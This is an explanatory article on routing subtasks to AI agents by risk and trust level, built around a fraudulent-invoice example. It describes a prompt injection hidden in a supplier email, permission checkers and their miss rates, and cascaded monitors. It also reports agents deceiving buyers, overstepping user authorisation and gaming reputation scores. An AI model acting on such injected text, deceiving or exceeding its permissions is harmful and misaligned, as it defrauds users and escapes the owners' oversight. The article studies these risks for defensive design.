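# Routing subtasks to agents of differing trust levels according to risk

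## What risk-based routing is and what it is made of

In risk-based routing, a system splits a job into subtasks, estimates how much harm could follow from each, and gives each one to an executor that the system's owner trusts enough, or has restricted enough, to do it. An executor can be a language model (a program that reads and writes text), an agent (a language model with tools, so that it can search files, send mail or move money), a fixed program, or a person. Computer scientists have worked on the underlying problem since the 1970s in multilevel security, the design of computers that hold data of several sensitivity levels for users who are not all allowed to read the same files.

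An office job shows the parts. An employee tells an office agent: "A supplier has emailed new bank details and an invoice for 48,000 euros. Deal with it." That comes to five subtasks: read the email, check the invoice against the contract, change the bank details in the supplier record, pay, and reply. Suppose the company has four executors to choose from:

- the full agent, a strong model in the cloud with tools for mail, the supplier database and the bank account;
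- the reader, an equally strong cloud model with no tools, which takes text in and gives text back;
- the local model, a smaller one on the company's own server, which can open the contract archive but has no connection to the internet;
- the accountant, a person in the finance department.

Giving all five subtasks to the full agent lets a program that reads mail from strangers control the bank account. This is the obvious design, and it is fast and works on most days, but it exposes the account to invoice fraud, which commonly starts with a message like "please note our new bank details."

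### The five steps

The planner, which may be an agent or a program, begins by splitting the job into subtasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, gives a rule for how finely to split it, called contract-first decomposition. If a subtask's result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the planner splits it again, until each subtask has a test that some available executor can pass or fail. For example, "Deal with the invoice" has no such test, but "Does the account number in the email match the one in the contract?" does. Splitting also separates risks. If reading and paying the invoice are a single subtask, whoever reads it must also be able to pay it.

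Each subtask then gets a risk class, a category that reflects how much harm could follow from it. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, four of which bear most directly on harm: how severe a failure would be, whether anyone can reverse the effects, how much sensitive background the executor needs to see, and how hard the result is to check. They treat drafting an email as reversible but sending one to an outsider as irreversible. "Reply" in the supplier job therefore falls into two classes, and a careful planner would split it into drafting and sending.

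Whatever classifies the subtasks will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless subtask flagged as risky, as when the accountant has to stop work to approve a thank-you note. A false negative is a risky subtask let through as harmless, as when the change of bank details is classified as routine data entry. The first mistake wastes a few minutes and the second may cost 48,000 euros, so a classifier with a low overall error rate can still be a bad one.

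The router matches tasks to executors by comparing each task's risk class with each executor's trust level, which is how much harm the owner is willing to put that executor in a position to cause. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026) calls this principle "trust-to-risk alignment". A low-risk task gets a light check and a quick answer, while for a high-risk task the requester considers fewer candidates and demands stronger evidence from them, such as signed receipts. Tomašev and colleagues would let executors with a low trust level take tasks that need no background information, because those tasks are easy to isolate.

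The executor then works under constraints, or limits on what it can see or do. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to last only as long as the subtask and to cover only particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database without writing to it. The local model, for example, could open one contract but not the whole archive. Permissions would also shrink at every further hand-off, so that an executor passing on part of its work could not pass on all of its authority.

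Finally, the planner collects, checks and combines the results. If a check fails on reversible work, the system can try again with a different executor. If a check fails on irreversible, high-stakes work, the system should stop or call a human. Subtasks that each looked harmless can also add up to something dangerous when their results are combined.

All this takes time and money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should skip the procedure. Looking up the supplier's postcode is one such task.

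### The same machinery, used to save money

Much of the research on routers is about cost rather than harm. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems that send easy requests to cheap models and hard requests to expensive ones. Some choose a model before any model has answered. Others, called cascades, let a cheap model answer first and bring in a stronger one if the answer looks poor. RouteLLM, one of the systems in the survey, closed half the quality gap between a weaker model and GPT-4 while sending GPT-4 only 13.4 percent of the requests. Random routing would have had to send it 49 percent to get the same result.

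Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, carry the idea down to subtasks. A lead model builds a web application and hands suitable pieces to a cheaper worker, guided by a score that Arya and Jain compute beforehand for each kind of subtask:

$$D = \delta \times \text{Saving} - (1-\delta) \times \text{Risk}$$

Saving is the fraction of the cost saved by using the worker, and δ is an adjustable setting between 0 and 1. The lead is instructed to delegate the subtask when D is at least 0.15, keep it when D is −0.15 or lower, and decide case by case in between. With δ at 0.75, the average score on ten test applications was 78.5, compared with 70.2 for the lead alone, and the cost was 19 percent lower.

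Risk means something narrow in this formula: how much worse the worker's output is than the lead's, according to a third model's grades, taking the midpoint of the average drop and the worst one. And a large enough saving outweighs it. On backend logic, the code that runs on an application's server, the worker is 77 percent cheaper. Grades run from 0 to 1, so Risk cannot exceed 1, and with the dial at 0.75 D cannot fall below 0.33. The advice would be to delegate however badly the worker did. Arya and Jain know that cost isn't everything, and remark that a production team may want to keep sensitive code, such as the code that logs users in, with the lead "regardless of savings". Risk-based routing turns that exception into the general rule. The owner first fixes which executors may touch a subtask at all, and price can only choose among those. (Owners do redraw the line when false positives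 annoy enough people, but that is a change of policy. A discount does not do it by itself.)

The two purposes can conflict. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark in which routers that choose by topic can send jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) to weaker, less safe models, and simple requests to the strongest model. If a company installs a cost router and a risk policy separately, the router may undermine the policy.

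Risk-based routing can share parts with routing by difficulty. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would also send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, likened this safety routing to the existing routing for questions that need extra thought, and said that it works message by message.

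### Different risks call for different executors

Which model should handle a risky subtask depends on where the harm would come from. In the distress case, the subtask goes to a stronger model, but in other cases it should go to a weaker one, or the model's strength hardly matters.

When a requester might misuse the answer, a less capable model is the better executor, because even its most willing answer gives an attacker less help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this reason for fallback, which means handing a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model instead of refusing it. The reasoning holds only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Using a model that is merely cheaper and easier to jailbreak increases the risk. When a person is in distress, the harm would come from a clumsy answer, and OpenAI prefers its reasoning models for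 these cases because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

Input from strangers also brings the risk of prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. The supplier's email might contain, in white letters on a white background, an order to approve the invoice and delete the message. OpenAI, writing about browser agents, lists emails and attachments among the places where such text can hide, and sending money among the possible results. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A stronger model may follow fewer of these hidden instructions, but taking away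 its tools protects more reliably. Without tools, the agent reading the email may well obey the order and write "approved", but no money moves unless someone acts on what it wrote.

Taking away the reader's tools does not protect against lies. If the email contains no hidden instructions but gives a thief's account number, the reader will report that number as given. Injected instructions and lies are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI finds that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the deception con artists use on people.

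When the data are private, a model on the user's own hardware has the advantage, even if its abilities are modest, because fewer outsiders can see the data. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps private values on the device and lets a stronger cloud model plan with placeholders. If the user asks what Alice will have left in the bank after paying her rent, the cloud model receives only the labels BALANCE and RENT and returns a plan to subtract RENT from BALANCE. The device then fills in the figures and does the sum. Any private detail that the model on the device fails to recognise still goes to the cloud. *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the device rate the sensitivity of the details in each request and then choose between the device, the cloud and a mixture of both. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that routing by sensitivity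 itself leaks information, because anyone who can see that a question stayed on the device can infer that it may be sensitive.

Tomašev and colleagues give a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as examples of actions that can't be undone. They want stricter limits on such actions and, where the stakes justify it, a person's approval. People fall for forged invoices too, but the accountant can call the supplier on the number in the contract and can answer for the decision afterwards. People also tire, so the accountant can't review requests properly if the router sends them all. Tomašev and colleagues say a designer has to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without making too many errors.

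For the supplier job, a first assignment might look like this:

| Subtask | What could go wrong | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The text hides instructions | The reader |
| Check the contract | Confidential terms leave the company | The local model |
| Change the supplier record | Payments go to a thief | The accountant |
| Pay | The money does not come back | The accountant |
| Reply | The message reveals something and nobody can recall it | The full agent, with its mail tool only |

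No subtask here calls for a less capable model, since nobody suspects the employee of anything. Other entries are open to question. The email is untrusted, but it is also private because it contains a supplier's bank details, and the reader runs in the cloud. The local model with its archive access switched off would address both concerns, but it is a weaker reader. Changing the supplier record is easy to reverse on its own, since someone can type the old number back in. It belongs with the accountant only because a payment follows it. So a router that ranks executors on a single scale from safe to dangerous will misassign some of this work, and so will a classifier that looks at each subtask in isolation.

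### Trusted, trustworthy and constrained

"Trust" is an awkward word here because it has a different meaning in computer security than elsewhere. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook on the subject, Ross Anderson adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, describes trusted components as "those that can hurt you". In the usage of the 1980s, trustworthy components came with evidence that they would not hurt you.

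By this standard, the full agent becomes trusted as soon as the company connects it to the bank, even if nobody has tested it. A trust level is likewise a permission that the owner grants. Tomašev and colleagues instead use "trust" to mean the delegator's belief that an executor can do the task in line with its instructions and the intent behind them, which is an estimate of trustworthiness. The permission should follow from the estimate, but it is easy to make the reverse inference and assume that an agent must be reliable because it has had access to the bank account for a year.

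Constraining an executor is different again because it limits the harm the executor can do, so the owner needs to rely on it less. Gollmann gives the example of a flaw in a program. An attacker might use the flaw to take over the machine if the program runs with full system privileges, but the same flaw matters much less if the program runs with few. He also warns against reading a restriction as a sign of suspicion. Partners in a research project get access to the project's files but not to each other's entire systems, because the project doesn't require more. Likewise, the reader model has no tools because its task doesn't require them, and it may be the most trustworthy model the company has.

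Even so, the company may rely on the reader. If the accountant pays based on its summary, a false summary can cost 48,000 euros, even if the reader has no tools. The company also relies on the parts that do the routing. A classifier that marks the new bank details as routine can break the policy without handling the money, and so can a router that picks the full agent for the payment. The classifier, the router and the planner all count as trusted in Anderson's sense. If the planner has to open the supplier's email to split the job, it has already taken in whatever the sender wrote there.

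## How the risk of a task is judged

A risk class combines how likely a subtask is to do harm with how bad the harm would be. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the risk also depends on whether the action was authorised. Paying 48,000 euros into a new account is the same operation whether the finance director approved it this morning or nobody did. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) is a benchmark of such cases. Each scenario keeps the request and the policy fixed and changes only the evidence of authorisation, so a checker that looks only at the operation must get some cases wrong.

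Deployed systems therefore weigh harm against permission. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve low-risk actions by itself, but high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a model graded past sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two scales from 0 to 10, one for how explicitly the user had asked for an action and one for its harm. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

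### Scoring the supplier job

The names that Tomašev and colleagues give the four characteristics closest to harm are criticality (the severity of a failure), reversibility, verifiability (the ease of checking the result) and contextuality (the need for sensitive background). The supplier job might score like this:

| Subtask | Criticality | Reversibility | Verifiability | Contextuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
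| Read the email | Low | High | High | Low |
| Check the contract | High | High | High | High |
| Change the supplier record | High | High until the next payment | Medium | Medium |
| Pay | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Draft the reply | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Send the reply | Medium | Low | High | Low |

The record and the payment get only a medium score for verifiability. Anyone can compare two account numbers, but finding out who owns the account takes a phone call.

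Adding up the columns would give a poor risk score. A thank-you note is as irreversible as a payment, and nobody minds. Checking the contract is critical, but the numbers either match or they don't. Where such a cheap and decisive test exists, Tomašev and colleagues would allow "trustless" delegation, in which the company relies on the test instead of the executor. (The contract still has to stay on the company's server, because it is confidential.)

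Hidden instructions get in when the agent reads the email, yet that step scores low in every column. None of the eleven characteristics covers who wrote the input. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, begins with that question and treats anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted. It puts the risk specific to agents near zero if an agent takes in no untrusted input. The planner therefore needs a fifth column for untrusted input, where the email would score high.

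### Requests, subtasks, tool calls and context

A router that judges the whole request decides once, before planning begins, so it can choose the planner as well. But a request like "Deal with it" shows no danger until a planner turns it into a payment. In a conversation, the latest message alone can also mislead. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier turns reveal the user's intent and safety violations that a single-turn classifier would miss.

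Judging each subtask separately helps the router choose an executor, but it can obscure where the task came from. When Claude Code delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check at the time of delegation, when it is still clear that the agent chose the task. A second check runs when the subagent returns its work and covers everything it did, in case it encountered a prompt injection.

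A tool call is more concrete still, since it contains the amount and the account number, but someone still has to decide what counts as one action. Claude Code's checker treats a chain of commands as a single action, and when the agent writes and then runs a script, it evaluates what the script does. A checker can still miss risk that arises only from a combination of actions. A transfer to a saved payee looks routine unless the checker connects it with the change to the supplier record a minute earlier.

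The checker could also read everything the agent has read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that context helped Anthropic's classifiers stop jailbreaks. When separate classifiers checked inputs and outputs, hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. When one classifier read each output together with its input, they found two in 226,000, about half the rate, but the classifier used 50 percent more computing. Two is a small number, but the explanation is plausible, since an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent to a classifier that can't see that the question used the phrase as code for chemicals.

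Anthropic chose the opposite for its coding agent. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker, and hidden text on a web page never reaches it. In Anthropic's tests, the checker was worse at catching overreach when it also saw the explanations and output. It missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Without the tools' output, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it. This matters in the supplier job, where the doubt is about where the account number came from.

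### Rules, classifiers and language models

Fixed rules take the least computation. They might allow every file read and send every payment above 1,000 euros to a person. They give the same result each time, anyone can audit them, and clever wording can't change the result. Much of the traffic in deployed systems needs no other check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a fixed boundary around the files and commands the agent may use. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without a check because version control keeps the old text.

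Rules fail when people write them too broadly. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules, and Anthropic found many that allowed any command starting with an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows anything. Checking an action against a rule also can't reveal that an account number belongs to a thief.

A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a score. The kind that needs the least computation, a probe, reuses numbers that a language model already computes when processing text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations. Such classifiers can fail on text unlike their training examples. Kramár,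 Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them.

A language model can judge risk from a written policy, which the owner can change by editing a paragraph. Claude Code's default policy has more than twenty blocking rules, some narrow exceptions, and instructions for reading the user's intent. Under these instructions, "Can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorise any action. Running the model takes time and money, and its verdicts can vary. *Auto review*, by the code editor company Cursor, reports that when the same case was run repeatedly, a split such as six approvals and four blocks usually meant that the policy or the prompt was too vague. If the reviewer gets too many mundane requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends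 adjusting the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

### Cascades

Most of these systems combine the methods in a cascade, starting with those that use the fewest resources. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) uses four levels: fixed rules, pattern matching alongside a small classifier, a language model limited by default to 100 calls a day, and finally a person. The action stays blocked if the person doesn't answer within five minutes or if an error occurs at any level. Chen and colleagues use a cascade of two classifiers. The first marks every request as safe or unsafe, and the second assigns each unsafe request to one of nine hazard categories. The operator can then send a request likely to produce misinformation to one model and block a privacy violation outright.

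In Claude Code's checker, a fast filter gives a yes or no without reasoning, and only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. The slower stage removes most false positives, but it can't catch anything the filter let through, and it wrongly clears some actions the filter was right to flag. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 8.5 percent after the filter and 0.4 percent after both stages, while the share of real overreach cases missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

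Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds instead. Prompts with a low probe score pass, those with a high score count as attacks, and a language model judges only those in between. This cascade had a lower error than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Adding a weaker judge can improve the result if it makes different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But a cascade doesn't always reduce error. In *CT0* (2026), a cascade ran its language model on about a third of the inputs and caught 94.4 percent of harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. On a smaller sample, the language model alone caught 96.7 percent with the same rate of false positives, so the cascade saved money but didn't improve detection.

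The first stage runs on every input, so it can account for most of the system's computation. In an earlier cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the screening model was a third the size of the main one but used 77 percent of the computation. They then replaced the screening model with a probe, which escalated 5.5 percent of traffic. The new system used 3.5 percent as much computation as the classifiers that preceded it and refused 0.05 percent of requests.

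A bad first stage, however, can undermine a good second one. *Escalate or Close* (2026) estimates that a website with ten million requests a day would pay about $93,000 a year to screen them all with a small model called Jev. An even cheaper filter that forwards only the most suspicious fifth of requests to Jev reduces that bill. In a test on a type of attack missing from the training data, which tries to reach files outside a website's own folder, Jev alone escalated 99 percent of attacks. That figure fell to 19 percent when the first filter was a simple model of short text sequences, 79 percent when it was a small trained language model, and 97 percent when it was a set of fixed rules. The same rules did little to detect attempts to bypass a login, and the two stages together escalated only 29 percent of those.

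### Measured error rates

Several tests of permission checkers for coding agents have produced very different results. The largest independent test appears in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Dangerous or forbidden actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach, 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
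| Anthropic: one planted command in each of 1,053 sessions | 11% | No figure |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overreach, real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Fokou: 280 attack cases | 1.1% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The planted commands were plainly dangerous. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job, swapped one permission prompt per session for such a command, and recorded whether they approved it. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and Claude Code's checker stopped 89 percent. (The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than at their jobs.)

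Yang and colleagues tested instead whether the checkers could catch actions the user had not permitted. They gave the agents 128 maintenance tasks with loosely worded requests, such as deleting old experiment files, where the answer key allowed only the user's own files. For 132 of the 143 actions that overstepped, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the checkers did not have the rule they needed. Stronger models did not help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 with one stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with another, but only because that model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

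Adding a sentence to the request that named the environment, owner and project the agent could touch reduced misses to between 8 and 26 percent and also reduced false blocks. More context helped only once these limits were explicit. In a common test procedure with nine models, tool outputs did not reduce misses under the vague requests, but they reduced misses from 9 to 2 percent when the request stated the limits. For the supplier job, adding "pay only accounts listed in a signed contract" to the request would probably help more than using a better model.

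The 17 percent in Anthropic's test comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were also about permission. In these, the checker identified the danger but treated a vague remark by the user as consent. A high approval rate is not evidence of safety. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex's reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox. This shows that it rarely blocks an action, but not how many of the 713 a careful person would have stopped.

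### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates the chance r that a task is dangerous. Let L be the extra loss when a dangerous task reaches the general executor instead of a restricted one, and c the loss when the router restricts a harmless task. Using the general executor then costs rL on average, and restricting costs (1 − r)c. Restricting is cheaper when

$$rL > (1-r)c, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

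If the accountant's check costs 10 euros and a fraudulent payment would lose 48,000 euros, the threshold is 10/48,010, or about one in 4,800. For a thank-you note that could cause embarrassment valued at 20 euros, the threshold for the same check is one in three. L includes only the loss that the restriction prevents. If the accountant would catch just half of the frauds, L drops to 24,000 euros and the threshold doubles.

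Dangerous tasks are usually rare, which makes most alarms false. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 tool calls and found only 0.8 percent that appeared irreversible, and most irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, do no harm. Take a million tasks of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier that detects 95 percent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It flags 95 dangerous tasks and 9,999 harmless ones. Under 1 percent of the flagged tasks are dangerous:

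$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

There are about 105 false alarms for every real catch, so restricting every flagged task is still right if a dangerous task costs more than about 105 times as much as a needless restriction. With the invoice figures, the false alarms cost about 100,000 euros and the catches prevent losses of 4.56 million euros. If a fraud cost only 500 euros, the catches would save only 47,500 euros, and the company would lose money by acting on every flag. Restricting the unflagged tasks as well would cost 9.9 million euros and prevent five frauds worth 240,000 euros in total.

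A second stage would make the flags more reliable but might not save money overall. Claude Code's reasoning stage kept about 5 percent of the filter's false alarms and 89 percent of its correct flags. If the proportions were the same here, 15 percent of the tasks still flagged would be dangerous. The company would save about 95,000 euros on checks but lose about 500,000 euros to almost 11 more frauds. For these payments, it should therefore send everything the first stage flags to the accountant.

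That assumes that the accountant stays alert through 10,000 reviews and that nobody disguises tasks to get past the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. As reviewers tire, each restriction prevents less harm, so L falls and the threshold should rise.

### When the scores are wrong

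The formula works only if r is calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 tasks with a score of 1 percent is dangerous. Training data can easily make r miscalibrated. If half the training examples were dangerous, a classifier with the error rates above would give a flagged task a score of about 99 percent, while the correct figure in real traffic would be the 0.94 percent calculated above.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in a risk estimate does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. Its example is a failed software test at Mozilla, which may point to a real fault or a random glitch. Dismissing a real fault wastes two hours of work, withdrawing a sound change wastes one, and asking a person takes 15 minutes whether or not the fault is real. Asking therefore loses the least time on average when the chance of a real fault is between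 12.5 and 75 percent. Estimating that chance at 30 percent when it is really 50 doesn't affect the decision, but estimating it at 80 percent when it is really 70 leads the system to withdraw a change that a person should have checked. If the threshold for payments is one in 4,800, a classifier that can't distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 will often put a payment on the wrong side, and the company would need tens of thousands of labelled payments to notice.

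A language model's estimate can also shift when the prompt mentions the penalties for errors. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four models estimate whether proposed code changes would fail their tests. In one prompt, both kinds of error carried the same penalty. In another, accepting a bad change carried ten times the penalty of rejecting a good one. The evidence was identical, but the estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, though for one model this may be ordinary variation between runs. Three of the four models gave lower chances of failure, on average, under the ten-to-one prompt. Under that prompt, every model's decisions were worse than rejecting all the changes.

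Kudum and colleagues therefore tried asking only for the risk and applying the costs afterwards in ordinary code. This avoided the large losses, but at a cost ratio of ten to one the system accepted no changes, because its risk scores were too inaccurate to justify accepting any. At that ratio, the owner would have to send every change to a person or find a better classifier.

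## How executors are rated and matched to tasks

Besides judging the risk of each subtask, the owner has to decide how far to trust each executor, usually based on its past work. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, checkable history of an executor's work, while trust is a private threshold for how much a delegator must believe in the executor before giving it a particular kind of task. Two companies can therefore look at the same record and decide differently. An agent that got 95 of 100 translations right may be good enough for hotel brochures but unacceptable for surgical consent forms.

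A delegator can accept an agent with restrictions instead of refusing it outright. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority, low-trust agents work with a cap on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions and any it has passed on to other agents.

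### From a record to a score

The usual way to turn a record into a number comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who wrote for online markets such as eBay. Before seeing any evidence, the owner treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *a* successes and *b* failures, the plausible success rates follow a Beta distribution, and its average is the score:

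$$\text{score} = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}$$

A new executor starts at 0.5. Seven successes and one failure give 0.8, and 40 successes without a failure give 41/42, or about 0.98.

Suppose the full agent in the supplier job earned its score of 0.98 by paying 40 postage bills of 20 euros each. Taken at face value, the score implies a failure chance of one in 42. On a payment of 48,000 euros, the expected loss is about 1,140 euros, while the accountant's check costs 10. By the threshold formula, the agent could pay unchecked only if its failure chance were below about one in 4,800, which would take roughly 4,800 successes in a row. The score is also only an average: with the same prior and the same 40 successes, there is a one in 20 chance that the agent's true failure rate is above 7 percent.

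The more serious problem is that postage bills aren't representative of invoices in general. The formula assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, but nobody had a reason to attack a 20-euro postage bill.

Jøsang and Ismail let the owner weight each result by the value of the transaction. If a payment of 48,000 euros counts as one full success, the 40 postage bills together count as one sixtieth of a success, and the agent's score falls from 0.98 to 0.504. The lower score better reflects that the company knows almost nothing about how the agent handles large payments.

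Older results also count for less, because an executor can change. For example, a model provider may replace the model behind an agent overnight. Each new result multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. A lower factor makes the score react faster but bases it on less evidence. With a factor of 0.985, the results together never count for more than about 67 tasks, so the score of an agent that never fails levels off at about 0.985. That is too low to justify an unchecked payment of 48,000 euros, however long the agent has behaved well.

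### Reputation as something to cash in

A good score can also help someone commit fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between honest work and cheating for AI agents that sell services. They describe a reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how many interactions the ratings are based on). Both bring in more business, so clients entrust the agent with larger sums. At each point the agent can work honestly and keep its future income, or take some of the money it is handling and start again under a new name. A mature reputation therefore gives the agent both more to lose and more to gain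 by cheating. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how quickly a cheat can get back into business, and a software agent may need only a new account. Gatta and colleagues find that deposits the agent forfeits if it cheats can restore discipline but also make honest work more expensive.

Language models can find this strategy. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers in a simulated shop where only the sellers knew the quality of the goods. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they advertised poor goods as good ones. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that went to the buyer if the claim turned out false. The sellers' goal was profit, so the result concerns agents whose owners want them to make money from strangers, and is weak evidence about an agent that works for its own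 company.

People also fake public records. ERC-8004 is a protocol that keeps identities and feedback for AI agents on public blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the data in its registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, which covered more than 170,000 registered agents. A single feedback record could change an agent's score, and the median cost of manipulation was under six cents. The researchers flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake identities. On two of the three blockchains, removing those reviewers' feedback left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no valid feedback.

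A company that routes work among its own four executors can avoid fake reviewers by keeping its own log, but thin or lopsided records are harder to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. The full agent would then have a good record for postage and an empty one for new bank details. A cautious company router that sends an agent only easy work will inflate its record in the same way, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

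### Granting and withdrawing permissions

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, turn such scores into a rule for permissions. They keep five scores for each agent instead of one, covering the accuracy of its claims (epistemic trust), how cooperatively it behaves, its role, its social accountability and the rules of the institution. Each is a Beta score with a forgetting factor, in which a failure counts more than a success. If a failure counts three times as much, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 0.75, and one that is right 30 percent of the time at about 0.13.

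The scores then depend on each other. If cooperative behaviour is worth little in an agent that gets its facts wrong, the behavioural score $T_2$ shrinks with the shortfall in the epistemic score $T_1$:

$$\tilde{T}_2 = T_2\,\bigl(1 - C\,(1 - T_1)\bigr)$$

*C* is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. With *C* at 0.5, a behavioural score of 0.8 drops to 0.48 if the epistemic score is 0.2. A combined score Φ then averages the five adjusted scores in a way that leans heavily towards the lowest. The agent gets capability *c*, such as the use of a payment tool, only if

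$$\Phi \ge \theta_c \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{T}_\ell \ge \theta_{c,\ell} \text{ for every score } \ell \text{ that } c \text{ requires.}$$

The owner sets the thresholds θ, with higher values for riskier capabilities. The controller repeats the test at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as the agent fails it.

To test the rule, Nipu and colleagues simulated one agent 400 times. At step 80, the agent's accuracy fell from about 90 to 30 percent, but it stayed agreeable. Their controller withdrew the permission after 3.1 steps on average, whereas one that tracked only behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

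The simulation used no language model. It drew each success or failure at random from a fixed probability, so it assumes a check that can tell when an agent is confidently wrong, which is the hardest thing to get in practice. With the settings used, three steps of poor accuracy typically lower the epistemic score by less than 0.1, so for the system to react that quickly, the combined score must have been close to its limit before anything went wrong. An honest agent with a little bad luck could therefore lose its permission too, and Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happens. Even three steps are too many for irreversible work, because if the agent's first bad act is to pay 48,000 euros to a thief, the score falls after the money has gone.

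### What agents give away to agents they trust

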